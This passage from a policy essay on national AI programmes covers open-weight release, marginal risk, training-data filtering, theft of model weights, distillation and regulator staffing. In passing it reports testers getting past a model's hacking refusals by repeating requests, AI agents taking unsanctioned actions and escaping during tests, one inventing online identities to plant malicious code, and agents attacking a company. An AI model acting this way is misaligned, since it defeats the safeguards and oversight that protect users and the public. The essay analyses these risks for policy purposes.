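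Regular reports to parliament are easier to arrange. The law could require a ministry to tell legislators which dangerous-capability tests it ran, who ran them and whether it overruled any warning. The Fukushima commission went further and recommended a permanent parliamentary committee with its own expert advisers. Korean legislators have already questioned Bae about the frontier programme and got answers. Legislators could discuss classified systems in closed session. This remedy is much weaker in Saudi Arabia, which has no elected parliament.

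Testing by another country's institute would suit states that can't create a credible regulator at home. British testers, for example, have no stake in HUMAIN's success and wouldn't lose their jobs for criticising the crown prince's company. Saudi Arabia would have to let them publish their findings, because otherwise it could ignore a bad result. It might agree because foreign customers are more likely to trust a model that outsiders have tested.

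## Open-weight release requirements and the spread of dangerous capabilities

Developers can withhold a model because of a bad test result only if they get the result before publishing the model's weights. Many public programmes encourage developers to publish weights so that local companies and universities can build on the model. Most of today's national models are too weak for publishing their weights to add much danger, but the same terms could apply to stronger models later.

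### What public programmes ask for

South Korea's terms are the best documented. When the science ministry invited applications for its model contest in June 2025, it said the models would be "open source-oriented", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*. The government's share of a team's costs would depend partly on how open the team's release was. The ministry also planned to judge teams partly on how many other models were derived from theirs, so a team would gain if many people downloaded and altered its model.

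When the ministry chose the first five teams that August, it gave credit for release policies that let other companies use the models commercially, The Asia Business Daily reported. By the following February, such release was close to a requirement. When Motif joined the contest, an official promised to "release all areas from the model to the software as open source", including the weights, according to the newspaper's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call*.

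In August 2026 the outside experts could award up to 15 of the 100 points for a team's wider impact and its plans to contribute to the country (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). Openness probably earned only some of these points, but safety was also only part of a test worth 15 points.

None of these reports mentions an exception for a model with dangerous capabilities. The ministry might grant one if a team asked, but under these terms the team could lose points or money by asking. At least two of the three remaining teams have published their models. LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free commercial use, according to The Korea Herald's *LG unveils Korea's largest AI model with 750 billion parameters*. Upstage released Solar Open 2 on similar terms.

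The government's planned frontier programme makes an exception to the open-weight release requirement more urgent. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has compared frontier models to nuclear weapons, so he presumably would not want a model that dangerous to be published. He could write an exception into the programme's terms before any company signs them.

Elsewhere, openness is often a project's purpose. The makers of Switzerland's Apertus wanted outsiders to be able to audit it, and the European Commission funds OpenEuroLLM to build open models. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center leads Spain's ALIA project, whose models are also free to download. Developers of such projects would find it awkward to withhold a dangerous model, because their funders paid for something the public could have. India's AI mission supports private companies, so whether the public gets the weights can depend on the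 funding terms, as in South Korea.

### Why publication is different from access

A provider that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, close accounts, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, as UK AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If Upstage deleted Solar Open 2 from its download page, existing copies would still work. A compressed version runs on two Nvidia H200 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Upstage unveils Solar Open 2, open-weight AI model built for autonomous tasks* (2026).

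Anyone with the weights can also train away a model's refusals. UK AISI's testers didn't need to do this with DeepSeek V4 Pro. When it occasionally refused a hacking task, they got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times.

Open models are useful partly because of this same permanence. A hospital that builds its records system on a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that the developer will change the model or switch it off. A developer can't give the hospital that guarantee and also keep the power to take the model away from criminals.

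### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger of publishing a model depends on what people can already download. The best open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones, though estimates of the lag vary.

| Estimate | Ability | Models or period covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
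| UK AISI | Hacking | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general estimates come from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, its researchers take the best open model and find the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This definition of catching up is generous because the open model can score somewhat lower. If they require a higher score, the lag increases from four months to six.

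Even six months may understate how far open models lag. They tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warned that poor hosting may make open models look worse on private tests. Leading companies also keep some of their best models private, and Epoch AI can't include models without enough public scores. Grogan's claim in March that open models had reached the frontier is therefore hard to defend.

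UK AISI's range for hacking comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

The newest figure for the lag, six to seven months, is from a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests, so this does not necessarily mean that open models have fallen further behind since the summer. But a wider gap would not be surprising, because in April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute would not predict whether open models would repeat them.

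Attackers can still do a lot of damage with a lagging model. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the corrected code is public before most users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A low price can also make up for some lack of skill. At advertised prices, a long run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run the weaker model about 70 times for the same money.

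### Marginal risk

Motif 3 illustrates marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. In August its score of 47 put it about sixth among the world's open-weight models, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. Anyone looking for help with an attack could already use about five open-weight models with greater general ability, so Motif 3 would have added very little risk unless it was unusually good at something dangerous.

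Publishing a national model is riskier when it is ahead of the best open model, because this brings forward the date when everyone has its capabilities. Suppose a closed model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software on 1 January, and open models will be able to do the same by 1 July. Defenders with access to the closed model will finish repairing the flaws on 1 June. If nobody publishes an equally good model before July, attackers will get the capability after the flaws have been repaired.

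Now suppose a government publishes a model with this capability on 1 April. Attackers have two months before the repairs are complete. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% in each unprotected month, the release adds about 2 percentage points of risk.

If the repairs will take until 1 September, there would have been two unprotected months anyway, in July and August. Publishing in April makes it five, which adds about 3 points. In both cases the marginal risk is roughly

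additional unprotected months × risk per month

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how quickly defenders can prepare. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw in days, while a country might need years to prepare its hospitals for a new pathogen.

#### A moving baseline

Judging every release by its marginal risk can miss risk that accumulates across releases, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten developers could each publish a model slightly better than the last and truthfully say that it added little, even if the ten releases together gave the public a dangerous model where it previously had only a harmless one. A government can avoid this by also setting an absolute limit, such as refusing to publish any model that substantially helps a novice make a pathogen.

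The baseline also depends on decisions in other countries. Chinese companies published most of the strongest open models. If they stopped, whether for profit or because the Chinese government told them to, a South Korean or French model could become the best one available for download without having improved. A ministry that approved open release when its model ranked sixth would then need to reconsider.

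#### Specialised abilities

A model can trail other models overall and still lead them in one dangerous subject. Suppose an index is the average of ten equally weighted tests, one of them in biology. A model that gains 30 points only in biology rises by 3 points on the index, which could easily leave it behind several open models with much less knowledge of pathogens.

National developers have commercial reasons to specialise in this way. LG is adapting its Exaone models for biotechnology, among other industries, and South Korea's food and drug safety ministry uses one of them to support reviews of new drugs. General models are already strong in biotechnology. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best ones outperformed experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work.

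The published lags cover general ability and hacking, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. These figures therefore don't show that a national model is months behind in biology.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open release often argue that taxpayers should be able to use a model they paid for. Bae made a version of this argument at his confirmation hearing in July 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development* reports that he said the contest should create an open environment for startups, small companies and academics. This is a good reason to give the public the benefits of a model, but doing so doesn't always require publishing the weights, just as taxpayers fund research on defending against biological weapons without expecting to read all of it.

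Outside scrutiny is a stronger argument for open weights. Researchers who have the weights can look for faults without the developer's permission, and government testers can use open models to practise their methods. Some safety research, including some of UK AISI's, requires access to a model's internals. A developer could give selected researchers private access, but it would then be choosing who scrutinises its model.

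The argument for open release that appeals most to governments is independence from suppliers, but a government gets this independence by holding the weights itself. South Korea would be no more dependent on foreign companies if it kept its models private. Publishing the weights extends that independence to other countries, and to local companies and universities that don't want to rely on their own government either. This may be the most valuable part of open release for a country that can't afford to train a model.

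Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated, because criminals can change their tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Papadatos seems right about hospitals. Many are slow to install even ordinary software updates, whereas Hugging Face has many employees who know how to run an AI model in an emergency.

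These benefits are large enough to justify publishing most national models today. If a model is ahead of other open models in a dangerous subject, a government could look for a way to keep some of the benefits without giving everyone the capability.

### Testing before release

A developer could publish a model only after it passes a dangerous-capability evaluation. A government that funds the developer can require this in the contract and withhold the final payment until the testers have finished.

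The testers would need to examine the model as a criminal might alter it, with its refusals removed and further training in the dangerous subject. Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI did this by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. It might have been slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI counted these findings in favour of release.

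A developer that tests its own model may stop looking for dangerous capabilities too early, so a national programme would do better to use outside testers. The testers would also need to leave a margin for error, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing weights, for instance by giving a model better tools, and a developer can't respond to such a discovery once the weights are published.

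The White House's voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability doesn't yet cover open models, according to The Next Web. R&D World, a trade magazine, reported in June that the cheaper open-weight models were below the capability level that would trigger a review. Not reviewing those models may have been reasonable, but a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one because it is the last chance to correct a mistake.

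### Releasing in stages

A developer can also offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. During the delay, the developer can learn how people misuse the model, and defenders can prepare.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos suggests how much defenders can do with early access. The company limited the model to about 50 approved partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. R&D World reports that Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, and that Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. But finding flaws isn't enough to protect users. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited the delay between a public fix and the update that delivers it, so a staged release should leave enough time for users to install the repairs.

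The delay could last until another open model is equally good at the dangerous subjects, since publication would then add almost no danger. A model two months ahead of the best open one would be delayed by about two months. If every developer followed this rule, nobody would publish first, and they would need another reason to go ahead, such as evidence that defences were ready. For now the opposite problem is more likely, because any developer with a comparable model can end the wait for everyone by publishing it.

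South Korea's contest penalizes teams that delay releasing their weights. A team that withheld its weights for four of the six months between evaluations would have fewer derived models and fewer outside users to show. The ministry could remove this penalty by judging a withheld model on its hosted version. A developer that withholds weights also has to pay to protect them from theft, an expense it would avoid by publishing them.

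### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering out text related to biological threats for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

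The researchers then tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier post-training methods. This is much better than any result from refusal training.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so an attacker who had the right documents could get help interpreting them. The researchers also measured knowledge with questions that stand in for weapons expertise. Their models were far smaller than K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion parameters, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

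Filtering training data also works better for some subjects than others. A developer can remove papers on making a pathogen more contagious and leave most of biology in place. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming, because finding and repairing a flaw requires most of the knowledge needed to exploit it. A model trained without that knowledge would probably be a worse programmer, and few national developers would accept this.

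South Korea's contestants are well placed to filter their training data because the ministry requires them to train from scratch. TAIDE's developers in Taiwan started from Llama, so they couldn't filter the data Meta had already trained it on. A company that wants to sell to biologists could publish a filtered model and keep an unfiltered one on its own servers for customers it has checked. It would have to plan this before training, perhaps a year before anyone knew how capable the model would be.

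### Trained staff and published methods

A government that withholds a model's weights will still spread some of the ability to build such models, because engineers change jobs and developers publish their methods. Upstage's technical report on Solar Open 2, for example, describes the model's design and training. Grogan points out that public reports also described the main techniques that made DeepSeek's training cheap, including a design that activates only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters at a time.

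South Korea's contest spreads expertise deliberately. Every team had to include university students, and the government offered up to 2 billion won a year to help a team recruit researchers from abroad. Teams that the ministry eliminates still receive that support until 2027. Motif's engineers designed their own architecture and training software before the ministry dropped the company, and they could take what they learned to another employer or country.

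A release rule can't stop any of this, but it does restrict a much easier route to dangerous capabilities. Somebody who has only the methods needs many chips to use them. The ministry, for example, gave Motif 768 Nvidia B200 chips to train its model. Somebody who has the weights of Solar Open 2 can run it on two chips with no training expertise. Criminals are far more likely to manage to run released weights than to train a model, while a hostile government could do either.

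Governments could ask developers to leave the most dangerous details out of technical reports, such as how to fine-tune a model for work on pathogens. Restricting the publication of general methods would be harder to justify, because these reports help outsiders check a developer's claims. Preventing engineers from changing jobs would be worse, and many of the best would probably leave before the rule took effect.

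Engineers who change employers will also take their safety habits with them. An engineer who has tested a model for dangerous capabilities, and seen a release delayed because of the result, can teach the next employer to run such tests and delay releases when the results warrant it.

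## Theft of model weights and the number of targets

A developer that decides a model is too dangerous to publish still has to stop others from stealing the weights. Each national effort that trains such a model gives thieves another target. The added risk depends on what they could steal there and how well the developer guards it.

### What a thief gains

A leading model's weights are the product of thousands of chips, a huge collection of data and years of research. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Somebody who copied the weights would avoid that expense. They would still need chips to run the model and a description of its design, though they might be able to work out the design from the weights. RAND put the running cost at under $5 per million tokens.

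Stolen weights are most useful to people who can't train a frontier model themselves. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train one but could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. That would probably be enough to run many copies of a stolen model.

The thief doesn't learn how to build the next model, and downloadable models may catch up with the stolen one within months. So a theft, like a deliberate release, mainly gives more people a capability sooner. Defenders know about a release the day it happens, but a theft may stay secret. RAND notes that most of the more advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

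The consequences also depend on who the thief is. Criminals might publish the weights, as *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* warns, and a single theft would then make the model available to everyone. A government would more likely keep its copy secret, but its theft could make a race more dangerous. In the 2013 race model, when teams know each other's strength, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and a rival that copies the leader's weights eliminates that lead.

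### RAND's five security levels

RAND's framework, based partly on interviews with about thirty experts, sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time and money. Each security level (SL) describes a system that should withstand the matching class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a newer RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same five classes.

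| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access |
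| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support |

The top two levels differ partly in how often states can mount the attacks each level is meant to stop. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful at the highest priority. A developer at SL4 would therefore be safe from most state theft unless one of those countries made stealing its model a top priority.

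RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would be enough to protect against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

#### Where the leading labs stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. If this is right, they can probably keep out criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. The essay relies on public information, so a company's real security may be better or worse than this estimate. Anthropic, for instance, has adopted at least one SL4 measure.

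Anthropic also had several lapses that spring. In April, a group of unauthorised people used access meant for a contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day the company announced the model's limited release. Anthropic had also exposed information about the model early by misconfiguring a website system, and it published the source code of its Claude Code program by mistake. Anthropic is not known to have lost any weights in these incidents, but they suggest the company was making fairly basic errors while it held one of the world's best hacking models.

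RAND counts one definite case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of a model among the best of its time leaked permanently. It cites the leak of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral leak reported in January 2024. The Mistral leak shows that a company with government backing can lose control of a model too.

### How more holders change the odds

In an invented example, three labs each have a 5% chance per year of having their weights stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is about 14%, by the same formula as for accidents. If two more labs with weaker security then train models, and each has a 20% chance per year of theft, the yearly chance of at least one theft rises to about 45%. Over five years, that chance would be about 54% with three labs and 95% with five.

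The calculation treats all five models as equally worth stealing. If the newcomers' models are much weaker, the chance that a leading model is stolen is still 14%, and thefts of the weaker models matter far less. National models today are roughly in this position. South Korea's planned model for finding software vulnerabilities could be an exception, because a thief might want it even though the Korean models it builds on are well behind the frontier.

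For newcomers to add to the number of targets, their weights must also be secret. Anyone can download K-EXAONE 2.0, Solar Open 2 or Apertus, and RAND points out that there is no value in guarding copies of a public model. Developers that always publish their weights are targets only during the short period between training and release. But a developer that starts withholding its most dangerous models, as a careful one should, becomes a target that day, so it needs good security in place beforehand.

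Thefts may not be independent, since labs buy the same chips and use much of the same software. At the other extreme, any failure that exposes a strong lab would also expose all the others. The yearly chance of at least one theft would then be 5% with the three strong labs and 20% once the weak ones join. Both totals are lower than if thefts were independent, but the weak labs still raise the risk, multiplying it by four instead of about three.

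If a national developer ever holds a secret model as good as the leading labs', weak security there would mainly help criminals, who are the thieves most likely to publish or sell it. If the leading labs really are at SL3, a capable state could probably steal their models already, so a poorly guarded lab in another country would only give it an easier route. A criminal gang would probably fail against the leading labs but succeed against a newcomer at SL2.

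### Security at state-backed developers

#### Ordinary organisations

A university or telecom company may protect its students' or customers' data competently and still be far below SL3. That level requires the developer to keep the weights on a few closely managed machines, watch for disloyal staff, hire elite outsiders to test its defences continually, and have two independent layers of security in case one fails. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

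South Korea's contest may have made this harder by requiring teams to include university students and helping them recruit from abroad. Some of RAND's experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to a model's weights, though others disagreed. If a team built a restricted system for using the weights, which RAND recommends from SL3 upwards, students and new recruits could work on the model without being able to copy it. But a team that could be eliminated within six months, and expects to publish its model anyway, has little reason to build such a system.

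METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists protecting model weights as a standard part of a safety framework, but few national developers have published one.

#### Classified sites

A government can offer guarded buildings, staff with security clearance and an intelligence service that may learn of a planned theft in advance, protection that a company can't easily buy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that the highest levels of security might require a state's help. A national developer with close ties to its government could get this help sooner than a private company that officials distrust.

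Secret government sites can still be breached. RAND's examples of severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. A smaller country also has to consider how much its opponents can spend. RAND assumes a budget of $1 billion for a top-priority operation, which is more than a quarter of the roughly $3.5 billion South Korea plans to invest in its whole frontier programme.

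Government backing could also attract more capable thieves. A foreign intelligence agency may ignore a telecom company's chatbot but take an interest in a model that the science minister has compared to nuclear weapons. There is no good public evidence of how often this happens, and spies have little reason to steal a model whose weights they can download. But if national status makes a developer a target for intelligence agencies and not just criminals, SL3 security would no longer be enough.

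### Foreign models in national data centres

Some governments want foreign companies to run their models in local data centres. The largest example in a country with its own national effort is the cluster planned for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. Any model OpenAI served from the site would need its weights stored there, which would give OpenAI another copy to protect.

An extra copy of a model's weights can add as much risk of theft as an extra lab. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has a 5% yearly chance of losing its weights at home and a 10% chance at a site abroad. The chance of losing them somewhere is 14.5%, about the same as for three separate labs at 5% each. The model abroad could also be one of the best in the world, which no national model currently is. For the UAE, hosting OpenAI's latest model could therefore add more to the risk of a serious theft than training Falcon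 does.

The host government might itself steal the weights. In its analysis of theft by states, RAND mostly assumed that a foreign country would try to take the weights secretly. It warned that security is much harder for organisations based in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. Officials there may control the building, the power supply and the staff's visas, and in a crisis they could also seize the machines.

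Confidential computing should help protect the weights. The chips keep them encrypted even while the model is running, so people with access to the machines can't simply copy them. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was a good next step, but the technology was not ready for production use in 2024. The supplier could also run only older models abroad and keep its best ones at home.

These protections conflict with many governments' goal in hosting a model locally, which is to keep it running if the US government or the supplier cuts them off. A supplier that holds the encryption keys can still switch the model off, but a host that holds them can run the model without the supplier's permission and may be able to copy it. The two sides could agree on a weaker model as a fallback, which would give the host some independence without putting frontier weights at risk.

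### Copying a model through its answers

A company can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice becomes contentious when a company distills another company's model in violation of that competitor's terms of service.

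Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a longer debate about how to distinguish fraud from standard industry practice.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. But knowing about it is different from directing it, so this doesn't make the companies national efforts.

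The agencies' account has at least one mistake or omission. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, though the dates of the copying would still be wrong. Anthropic's earlier statement makes it more likely that some large-scale copying took place, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

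It is also unclear how much the copying achieved. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but Transformer notes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its Kimi models' ability comes from distillation and how much from the developers' own skill. If most of it comes from distillation, a country with a modest budget could get close to the frontier quickly, and the number of developers with dangerous models could grow faster than expected from their spending.

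Distillation transfers less than theft because a copier learns only from the answers the model gives. If the provider reliably refuses to help with pathogens, that help stays out of the copier's training data, whereas a thief with the weights gets everything the model knows and can train the refusals away. But what distillation does transfer can spread widely. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download.

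Providers can respond by checking customers' identities, watching for unusual use and sharing what they find with other companies. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers they give suspected copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that providers can send such customers to a weaker model without telling them. A government institute running thousands of automated tests might look like a copier, and if the provider switched it to a weaker model, it would underrate the original model's dangerous abilities.

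Local hosting also complicates defences against copying. The agencies say that copiers spread their requests over many providers and cloud platforms to avoid detection. If a national data centre sells access to a foreign model, its operator has to watch for copying and share what it sees with the developer, or the data centre will become the easiest place to copy the model.

### Fewer sites and more secrecy

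One response to theft is to put the most dangerous development in a few heavily guarded sites. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, buildings and staff checks that would let American companies reach that level (SL5) if they needed to. Work on the details has begun, with a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers the more extreme case of a single project under the American government's direct control, without recommending it. Fewer sites would be easier to guard. But in the invented example, merging the three strong labs would reduce the yearly chance of a theft only if the merged project's chance stayed below 14%. The merged project would hold the most valuable model in the world, so the most capable states would probably make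 it their top target, and nobody has yet shown that a working AI lab can reach SL5.

Secrecy also makes safety problems harder to discover and report. The public learned of the July attack by OpenAI's agents because the victim was an outside company. A classified project might never admit outside testers, and its staff might fear prosecution if they raised the alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a protected channel for staff to dispute safety decisions, with a representative to keep them anonymous, and a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of a new model. These would help, but the board would still hear mostly from people inside the project. A single project also carries political dangers.

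A government can get much of the security with less secrecy by protecting model weights more strictly than research methods. Weights are files that can stay on a few machines. Research methods also exist in people's heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that protecting them at the highest levels could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication. They note that a developer might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its methods. Safety researchers could then still talk to colleagues elsewhere, and the developer could publish its test results and report its accidents.

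Strong security slows development, so a careful company that adopts it alone may fall behind a careless one. Security rules or public funding that covered every leading developer would prevent this. A national contest should likewise require or fund security for every team, so that a team doesn't risk elimination by protecting its weights.

RAND expects some of the strongest security measures to take years to put in place. South Korea's frontier programme is due to start in March 2027. If the ministry might want to withhold a model, then before the first training run it should choose buildings, machines and staff rules that guard against theft.

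## Whether building models helps a state oversee AI

Testing a model, guarding it and deciding whether to release it all take people who understand how such models work. One argument for national frontier efforts is that a government can get those people by building models:

1. Good oversight needs people who have trained large models.
2. People learn to train large models only by doing it.
3. A national effort keeps these people in the country and within the government's reach.
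4. A state with its own model has standing in international talks on AI safety.

Chavez suggests that a country with its own model would join the talks as a developer with expertise and a direct stake in the outcome, while other countries join as interested observers. He also notes that national models can attract researchers and engineers.

The argument could fail even if all four steps are true, because a state may be able to get the same expertise and standing without paying for a frontier model.

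### What training experience teaches a regulator

People who have trained models know how a developer can raise a benchmark score without improving the model, for example by letting the test questions into the training data. They can read a training log and notice a run that the developer left out of its report. They also have a good idea of what a criminal could get a published model to do with further training. A regulator without such people has to trust the developer's own account on many points, as Japan's nuclear regulator did before the Fukushima accident.

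But only some of the staff need experience training models. Biologists and hackers do much of the most important testing, and most of them have never trained a large model. Training models doesn't teach people to contain them, either. In late July, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during 122 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). One agent invented online identities to try to get malicious code into a real software project. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which have trained some of the most capable models, disclosed similar escapes that summer.

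Regulators can also learn a good deal from small models. Several UK AISI researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering information about biological threats out of training data. They learned something directly useful for setting release rules from models far below the frontier. But no one can learn from small models how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together, or how the most capable agents behave over a long task. A state that built a model behind the frontier would learn some of what it takes to run chips at scale, but not much about how the most capable agents behave.

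### How Britain staffed its institute

A state can also hire people who learned to train models elsewhere, as Britain largely did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, a job concerned more with policy than training. The institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* job advert also mentions Anthropic alumni. AISI has more than 100 technical staff but does not say how many came from commercial labs, so it is hard to tell whether it depends on a handful of such hires or on dozens.

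The institute recruited experienced people while paying less than private companies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Other countries would find this hard to copy, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the institute could hire people who already lived there. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes Britain as not home to any major AI developer, which is true only in terms of ownership. A state evidently doesn't need a national model to hire good evaluators, though it may help a lot to have a frontier lab nearby, whoever owns it.

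A national effort might create a similar pool of people in Seoul or Abu Dhabi. But they would work for the developer, so the regulator would have to persuade them to leave. South Korea's safety institute belongs to a model developer, which brings it close to that expertise but also gives it a conflict of interest. In a small country, the developer and the regulator may compete for the same few dozen specialists.

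A government could get more out of a national effort by requiring the developer to lend engineers to the regulator for a year at a time. The engineers would have to take no part in tests of their own employer's models.

Britain is becoming a less clear counterexample. Cosine, a London company, is using a public supercomputer to build Lumen Sovereign, which it calls the country's first sovereign frontier model. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme is providing the computing time, and Cosine wants the model ready for use by the end of 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026). UK AISI had built its team and reputation before the Lumen project, so the project did not contribute to either.

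Lumen may not get near the frontier either. The programme offers each startup up to a million chip-hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. If a chip does about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the full allocation comes to 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 70% of what LG used for the first K-EXAONE.

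### Access that other people control

The main weakness of the British approach is that the institute tests models built by others and has no legal power to demand access to them. By August, ministers had not ruled out legislation, but a British law could hardly compel an American company to defy its own government.

For a while, the companies' goodwill was enough to get the institute access to models before release. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the official record, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*. But on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could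 withhold new AI models*.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The testers regained access after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report, and by 12 October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

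The loss was only partial, since the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. It is also unclear whether Anthropic or the American government decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

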